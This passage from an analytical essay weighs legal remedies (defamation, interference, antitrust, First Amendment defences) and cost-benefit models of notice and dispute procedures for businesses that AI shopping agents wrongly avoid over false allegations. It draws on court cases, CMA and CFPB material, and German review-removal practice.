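| Antitrust | Market power and harm to competition, or unfair obstruction in Germany | Possible in Germany against a dominant company | Uncertain in Germany, weak in the US |

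Suing for interference with business looks promising because it concerns lost sales rather than reputation, but many US courts accept honest advice as a defence if someone asked for it. The parent did ask, and the advice from A's agent was wrong but honest. Once Northgate has sent its registration papers, A can no longer rely on an honest mistake because it knows that what its agent said is false. Northgate would still have to identify sales it was likely to make. It loses about 600 orders a year through A, but it can't say which parents would have bought a bicycle.

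A false advertising claim would be about what A tells the public about its service. If A advertised that its agent "compares every shop" while a block list removed some, the advertisement would be false. Northgate could argue that parents who believed it had no reason to look any further. The argument fails if A promises only a few good options.

German antitrust law may go further. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court heard a complaint from plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on penis enlargement. The overview stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body, which the plaintiffs feared would frighten patients away. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* explains that they lost because the rest of the text made clear that surgeons cut only ligaments, so the overview as a whole was not false. But the judges thought an objectively incorrect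 overview could amount to unreasonable obstruction by a dominant company. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that the decision opens antitrust law to companies harmed by false AI texts.

Two features of the Frankfurt decision could help a business that agents avoid silently. Obstruction is a kind of conduct, so a court might extend it from a false overview to an exclusion based on a false fact, although the Frankfurt judges didn't consider this. They also noted that the burden of proof may shift to a company that alone knows the relevant facts or can easily find them, and A fits that description because it has the records. But a business can bring this claim only against a dominant company, and an operator with half of a very small market may not be dominant.

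US antitrust law is less helpful, partly because each operator usually decides alone, unlike the traders who cut off Silver. In autumn 2026 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, which had complained that AI Overviews took their web traffic. In Mehta's view, their claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). Google may have a monopoly in search, but neither company made a compelling case that Google was exploiting it, according to Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*. A bicycle shop suing a much smaller operator would have an even harder case.

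### Rankings as free speech

Even if Northgate found a suitable claim, A could defend itself under the First Amendment. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank score of Search King, an Oklahoma company whose advertising business depended on these scores. Search King sued for interference with its business. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003, reasoning that a ranking is an opinion about a website's importance that nobody can prove false.

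Later courts extended this protection to complete exclusion. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), supporters of democracy in China sued a Chinese search engine for leaving their writing out of its US results. The judge compared the search engine to a newspaper editor who decides which stories to print. In *e-ventures v. Google*, Google had removed more than 200 of a company's websites as spam. The court let the case proceed in 2016 but ruled for Google in 2017, holding that such choices are protected whether fair or unfair.

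In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain such decisions to the users affected. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to explain would unduly burden expression. One appeals court had already thought Florida's version of that duty too burdensome for platforms that remove millions of posts.

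These cases make it unlikely that a US court would order A to recommend Northgate's bicycles. They are a weaker defence of the mistake about the fine, because Search King disputed a judgement about how important its website was, while Northgate disputes whether it paid a fine, which can be checked against records. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement that implies a false fact isn't protected just because it is called an opinion. That ruling helps Northgate only if the agent tells the shopper something, because a list with no reasons may not imply any fact.

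It is also unclear whose opinion an agent's choice expresses. The majority in *Moody* did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions about content to an AI model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Nobody at A ever concluded that Northgate discriminates, so the defence would be stronger for a block list that A's staff had compiled. An operator that compiles such a list has the clearest moral duty to explain it, but may also have the best constitutional argument against having to.

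Free speech also protects listeners. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued in *Speech Engines* (2014) that a search engine is best understood as an adviser to its users, who are entitled to its honest judgement. An operator that keeps using a claim it knows to be false isn't giving its users honest judgement. Editorial freedom also doesn't excuse every business practice. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. But that order rested on the newspaper's attempt to monopolise a market, and Northgate could not show such an attempt.

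A duty to write to Northgate would burden A's speech far less than the Florida law burdened social media platforms. A would write once for each allegation, not once for each lost order, and the letter would contain only facts from A's own records. Courts let governments require factual disclosures in advertising if these are not unduly burdensome, but how far that rule extends beyond advertising is disputed. A law requiring private notice of a specific accusation would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld, though one requiring an explanation for every low ranking probably would not.

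### Could liability increase silent exclusion?

If courts punish false statements but not omissions, operators may choose to leave businesses out. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Grünecker warns that broad liability could encourage excessive restriction. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google might withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it loses its appeal, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable.

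The incentive exists because small shops are easy to replace. If A earns $5 in commission on a bicycle whichever shop sells it, dropping Northgate costs A nothing as long as the parent buys elsewhere. If naming Northgate carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a lawsuit costing $100,000, each mention would cost A ten cents on average. A would save money by dropping every shop whose name resembles that of a firm with a bad record.

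But an operator becomes liable for accusing a shop, not for naming it, so A's agent could recommend Northgate's bicycle without mentioning the fine. The Munich case is a counterexample, since the later overviews still named the publisher and told readers not to confuse it with the other firm. One case can't show how operators will usually respond. A better test would compare how often AI Overviews in Germany named businesses with ambiguous names before and after the judgment.

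The danger is greater when the agent has already found an accusation against a shop. To avoid lawsuits, A might delete warnings from its agent's answers but let the agent keep using the reports to rank shops. Northgate would still lose the orders, and no customer could tell the owner why. Wolf River discovered its problem only because its customers had read the accusation.

If A checks the accusation before its agent ranks the shops, it prevents both the false warning and the lost orders, whereas checking and editing only the final answer prevents just the warning. Either check would protect A from a defamation claim, and editing the answer is probably cheaper. A duty to notify businesses of repeated avoidance would make editing alone less attractive, because A would have to write to Northgate even if its agent had never mentioned the fine to a shopper.

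## Weighing costs and abuse against the harm

Notifying businesses would cost operator A money, and most of the benefit would go to shops such as Northgate. A has little reason to do so voluntarily, because it earns the same commission whichever shop sells the bicycle. Whether a regulator should require it depends on how many avoided businesses are innocent and how much they lose. Nobody has measured either for AI agents, so the calculation has to start from invented numbers.

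### The cost of each corrected mistake

Suppose A's agent avoids 5,000 businesses in a year because of allegations, and 10% of the allegations are false. Notices cost $1 each, or $5,000 in total. A thousand businesses dispute the allegation, and A spends $150 on each dispute. Of those businesses, 100 appeal, at $1,000 each. The total is $255,000, or $51 for each avoided business.

If all 500 innocent businesses dispute the allegation and win, A spends $510 on each mistake it corrects. Suppose also that a false avoidance lasts six months without notice and one month with it. The procedure then pays for itself if innocent businesses would have lost more than $102 a month in profit on average. More generally, the break-even loss is

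$$L = \frac{C}{N f m (1-r)},$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $N$ the number of avoided businesses, $f$ the share of allegations that are false, $m$ the number of months saved, and $r$ the share of each loss that is a rival's gain.

The break-even loss is $102 a month only if $r$ is zero, but a parent who doesn't buy from Northgate usually buys from another shop, which earns the profit instead. If rivals gain 90% of what innocent businesses lose, the economy loses a tenth as much, and the break-even loss rises to $1,020 a month.

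An economist would subtract the rivals' gains, but a court compensating a company for defamation generally would not, because the company still lost the money through someone else's false statement. Northgate's claim to an explanation is like the defamed company's claim, so the lower threshold suits it better. But a regulator that makes every operator pay for a procedure should know whether the procedure also meets the higher threshold.

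Northgate passes both tests easily. It loses $7,500 a month, $3,750 of it through A. Fourteen shops with Northgate's losses through A would justify the whole $255,000, even if the other innocent businesses lost nothing. If rivals gained 90% of what these shops lost, it would take 136 of them. A more typical shop, which gets 1% of its sales through agents, would lose $375 a month to the same mistake, which is above the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

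The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even monthly loss | If 90% is a rival's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102 | $1,020 |
| 20% of allegations are false | $51 | $510 |
| 5% are false | $204 | $2,040 |
| 1% are false | $1,020 | $10,200 |
| Notice saves one month instead of five | $510 | $5,100 |
| Each dispute costs $300 | $162 | $1,620 |
| Each notice costs $2 | $104 | $1,040 |

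Of the facts an operator could measure, the share of false allegations matters most. How to treat rivals' gains matters as much, but that is partly a judgement about fairness. The price of a letter hardly matters. Northgate's loss of $3,750 a month through A exceeds every threshold in the table except two. Those two, both under the stricter test, are $10,200 if only 1% of allegations are false and $5,100 if notice saves only one month.

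Evidence from other fields gives only a rough idea of what share of accusations are false. In the FTC's 2012 study, about a fifth of consumers had a credit report changed after a dispute, but each report lists many items, so a much smaller share of items was wrong. Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews that broke its policies and published more than 1 billion. The blocked or removed reviews were about a fifth of the total, but a review can break the policies without making a false accusation.

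A could estimate the share of allegations that are false by investigating a random sample of 200, at a cost of $30,000. If 20 proved false, the share among all allegations would probably lie between 6% and 15%, and the break-even loss between about $70 and $170 a month. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a sample before deciding how elaborate a procedure to require.

### The UK regulator's estimate

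The CMA had to make a similar comparison before it imposed the Fair Ranking requirement on Google Search. Its *Consultation* (2026) put the cost to Google at up to £15 million over five years. About a third was for showing that Google obeyed its own ranking policy once the policy became binding. Handling complaints and announcing changes would each cost up to £1 million a year.

The CMA calculated how large the benefits would have to be to exceed the costs, but didn't estimate the benefits directly. Google had claimed that businesses get back £8 in profit from its search and advertising for every £1 they spend on its ads. The CMA used this claim and Google's UK advertising revenue to calculate that these services were worth at least £80 billion. An increase of less than 0.01% in this value would be enough to cover the cost of the requirement. The CMA also thought that British businesses spend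 at least several billion pounds on improving their position in search results, so saving less than 0.1% of that would be enough to pay for the duty to announce changes.

Lovehoney said it had spent more than £140,000 trying to resolve its complaint about SafeSearch, and a coupon provider said one Google policy had cost it over 80% of its UK turnover. If seven firms each spent as much as Lovehoney, the total would be about £1 million, the amount the CMA allowed for complaints each year. However, Lovehoney's spending may have covered several years, and a better procedure would not have saved all of it.

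Google replied that the CMA had understated the costs and had no good evidence of the benefits. In one French case, Google had paid an outside monitor who spent much of their time on publishers' complaints, and it expected the British rules to cost considerably more than that. It removed the amount from its published response, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Google also objected that the £80 billion included paid advertising, which the requirement doesn't cover, and that the claim about wasted spending on search rested on three publishers' accounts. It added that the rules would also hurt users, because engineers who deal with complaints have less time to improve the product.

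In its final decision, the CMA replied that the break-even figure stayed below 0.01% even without advertising. It considered that narrowing the complaints rules had met Google's concern about cost, partly because the CMA would now assess harm to markets itself. Having the CMA do this work moves some of the cost to the taxpayer.

Google has the stronger argument about benefits. Almost any cost looks small beside £80 billion, and a break-even percentage can't show that the gain will happen. The CMA also didn't know how often the decisions are wrong, which matters most in A's case. It had seen no direct evidence that individual rankings were unfair, and it had not audited Google's algorithms. The requirement may still be worth its cost, because £3 million a year is little for a company of Google's size and some firms' losses were severe. But a regulator can't use the estimate to decide how much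 to spend on correcting mistakes by shopping agents.

### How a business can remove true criticism

Businesses that did what the allegation says would also use A's procedure, and they account for 500 of the 1,000 disputes. If A clears 100 of these businesses, and each then costs shoppers $1,000 in orders that never arrive, the break-even loss rises from $102 to $142 a month. If A clears all 500, it rises to $302.

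A complaint procedure can clear almost every business that uses it, as online reviews in Germany show. The EU's Digital Services Act gives businesses a way to report a review as illegal, and German defamation law makes such a report easy to win. According to Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany*, if a business says it has no record of the reviewer as a customer, courts generally order the platform to remove the review unless there is evidence to the contrary. Most of the defamation requests Google receives use this argument, and Google warns that a removal doesn't mean the business has proved anything false.

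IamExpat's *Google reviews are changing in Germany, here's why* explains that Google takes the review down first and then asks the reviewer for proof of the visit, such as a receipt. Few diners keep a receipt for months in case a restaurant challenges their review. IamExpat says most reviewers don't answer Google's request, but it gives no figures. A former Google moderation specialist quoted in PPC Land's *German businesses systematically delete critical reviews using EU Digital Services Act* confirmed that the review stays down if the reviewer misses the deadline.

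Even mild criticism can be removed. Lead Stories' *Google Germany Has Low Threshold For Removing Defamatory Restaurant Reviews If Challenged* (2026) reproduces Google's notice to a customer whose whole comment was "It was fine", with three stars each for food and service. Fast Company describes a visitor to Berlin whose middling review of a bar was removed, and who only then understood why the bar's rating was so high. The magazine didn't name the bar, for fear of breaking German defamation law itself.

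Some German businesses have had hundreds of reviews removed, according to The Local's *How a Google Maps update exposes manipulated ratings in Germany* (2026). This is strong evidence that the procedure is easy to abuse, but it doesn't show how many of the removed reviews were honest. If rivals had flooded a business with fake reviews, it would also have a high number of removals.

In spring 2026 Google began showing the number of removals on each business's profile, as a range such as "11 to 20". Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* explains that the count covers the past year and leaves out reviews that Google has restored. The count doesn't affect the business's search ranking. It is a sensible check on a restaurant that removes every complaint. The same count would be unfair to Northgate, because a shop that corrected one case of mistaken identity would carry a public mark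 that shopping agents would read. An operator should therefore publish only combined totals across all businesses.

Under the German rule, the business wins if the reviewer doesn't respond, and the credit bureaus' duty to delete what they can't verify can have the same effect. A reviewer's silence shouldn't count as proof that the business is innocent if other evidence supports the warning.

### Disputes in bulk

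US credit-repair firms charge people to challenge entries on their credit reports. The CFPB says some firms dispute accurate entries as well as wrong ones, and that firms and individuals use its complaint portal to bypass the normal dispute process. Complaints about credit reporting rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025. The CFPB also blames social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes firms that charge a subscription fee and use bots and standard text to erase accurate credit history.

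The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees, saying the numbers reflect "massive issues" with people's credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. The CFPB's data don't show who is right. In 2025 companies returned about 63,200 complaints because an unauthorised third party was involved, roughly 1% of those they received, but a firm that hides its role is hard to catch. The three main bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with some relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. They may have corrected more real errors or given in more often to people who disputed accurate entries.

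The flood of complaints harms honest complainants whichever side is right. By mid-2025, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer complaints sent through the CFPB. If A took that long to answer Northgate and kept avoiding the shop in the meantime, Northgate would lose more than $6,000 in profit.

AI makes it almost free to write a dispute, but A still pays $150 to investigate each one. If all 4,500 guilty businesses sent one, A's total cost would rise to $855,000 and the break-even loss to $342 a month. If one in ten also appealed, as in the original example, the break-even loss would reach $502 a month. That is near the worst case, provided that A accepts a second dispute over the same allegation only when the business has new evidence. Unlike consumers, who can file repeated complaints with the CFPB, a business can file a dispute only if A's agent avoids it.

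### Businesses that are afraid to complain

Too few disputes can be as harmful as too many. One publisher told the CMA that it feared an appeal to Google could hurt its business more broadly, and others worried that keeping their content out of certain Google features would lower their ranking. Google says such interactions don't affect ranking, but a business that can't see how a company ranks it can't check this.

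If half of A's innocent businesses stayed silent for this reason, A would receive 250 fewer disputes and save $37,500. It would also correct only half as many mistakes, so the break-even loss would rise from $102 to $174 a month. A could reassure businesses by keeping disputes hidden from the people and software that rank shops, and by letting an outside auditor confirm this. Without these safeguards, a small number of complaints would be poor evidence that A's agent makes few mistakes.

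People who accuse a business have reason to be afraid too. A former mechanic who reports stolen bicycles might lose a reference or face a lawsuit.

### Testing the remedies

The CFPB now requires people opening an online account to confirm an email address and a mobile number, and tells third parties to disclose their role. It also tells consumers to exhaust their dispute rights with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) concludes that the agency wants people to deal with the bureaus directly rather than through intermediaries. Identity checks would stop a rival from writing in Northgate's name, but not a guilty shop from writing in its own. Strict checks also turn away honest people, as when TransUnion told Rebecca Sheppard it didn't believe her letter was hers.

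A deposit that A refunds to winners works better against bulk disputes. Suppose a standard letter has a 1% chance of success, which would be worth $2,000 to the sender. If disputes are free, each letter gains the sender $20 on average, so a firm might send thousands. With a $50 deposit, the sender loses an average of $49.50 in deposits per letter, more than the $20 it stood to gain. Northgate, with a 90% chance of winning, would lose only $5 on average. But a fraudulent shop with a 20% chance of gaining $5,000 would still pay, and the deposit would deter some small honest shops. A should therefore investigate the first dispute free of charge and ask for a deposit only if the business tries again without new evidence.

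Penalties for false statements can deter determined fraudsters. The CFPB has also begun to require people to attest that their complaints are true, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Attesting is no burden to an honest owner. If a shop sent A a forged registration, A could refuse its disputes for a year, though the shop should be able to appeal. But penalties for false statements don't apply to claims that are true but misleading. A restaurant, for example, may truthfully say it has no record of a diner who paid cash.

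The most valuable remedy is to keep well-supported warnings in place during a dispute. Suppose each investigation takes a month and a guilty business costs shoppers $200 in that time. If A suspended every disputed avoidance, as Google does with German reviews, shoppers would lose $100,000 to the 500 guilty businesses. If A instead kept the well-supported warnings, and these covered 400 of the guilty businesses and 25 of the innocent ones, shoppers would lose $20,000, but the 25 innocent businesses would stay under a warning for another month. The $80,000 saved would outweigh the harm to those 25 unless they lost more than $3,200 each on average that month. Northgate loses more than that through A, but its warning would be lifted because its registration papers refute the claim on the first day.

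### A full procedure, a tiered one or prevention

A tiered procedure would spend more on the cases where more is at stake. A would automatically notify only the 2,000 businesses that lose the most orders, and the rest could ask for notice. Suppose 600 businesses then dispute the allegation. A clerk can settle half of these disputes for $30 each by checking a document such as a company registration. The other half need an investigation costing $150 each, and 50 businesses appeal. A spends $106,000 in total and corrects 350 of the 500 mistakes.

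The CMA's rule for Google is also tiered, but it reserves the outside appeal for businesses that Google's staff have excluded. For shopping agents, the size of the loss and the kind of evidence are better criteria.

A could prevent mistakes by requiring better evidence before the agent avoids a business, either two independent sources for every allegation or a check that the accused business is the one in the report. Suppose either check costs $10 per allegation. The two-source rule prevents 300 mistakes but discards 10% of true warnings, because many fraud victims are the only source. The identity check prevents 200 mistakes and discards 1% of true warnings. Each prevented mistake saves six months of losses instead of five.

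The table includes shoppers' losses as well as A's spending. Its figures are based on the assumptions that A wrongly clears one in five of the guilty businesses that file a dispute, and that each guilty business that escapes a warning costs shoppers $1,000.

| Approach | A's spending | Shoppers' losses | Mistakes corrected or prevented | Break-even monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure for all | $255,000 | $100,000 | 500 | $142 |
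| Tiered procedure | $106,000 | $50,000 | 350 | $89 |
| Two sources before avoidance | $50,000 | $450,000 | 300 | $278 |
| Identity check before avoidance | $50,000 | $45,000 | 200 | $79 |

The full procedure corrects 150 more mistakes than the tiered one but costs $199,000 more, so it is worth the extra money only if those 150 businesses lose more than $265 a month each. These are mostly the smallest businesses. A shop that loses 12 orders a year to a mistake loses $75 a month, so on cost alone A shouldn't write to it unprompted, though A should still answer if the shop asks.

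Requiring two sources would not have helped Northgate, because several newspapers could have accurately reported the other firm's fine. The $10 identity check would have caught the mistake before the shop lost an order. Stricter evidence requirements are therefore worthwhile when they test the part of a claim most likely to be wrong, but they burden shoppers when they only add more sources.

An identity check can't detect a false accusation against the right business, so A would still need the tiered procedure. Suppose the check prevented 200 of the 500 mistakes and the procedure corrected 210 of the remaining 300. The easy cases would be gone, so A would have to investigate all 460 disputes at the full $150 each. The procedure's break-even loss would rise from $89 to about $163 a month, but the check and the procedure together would prevent or correct 410 mistakes for less than the cost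 of the full procedure.

If 90% of each loss is a rival's gain, these thresholds are ten times higher. Northgate's loss through A alone would still justify both the check and the procedure. The typical shop's loss of $375 a month would justify neither, so the case for protecting it in 2026 depends on fairness, or on the expectation that agents will soon handle far more than 1% of its sales.
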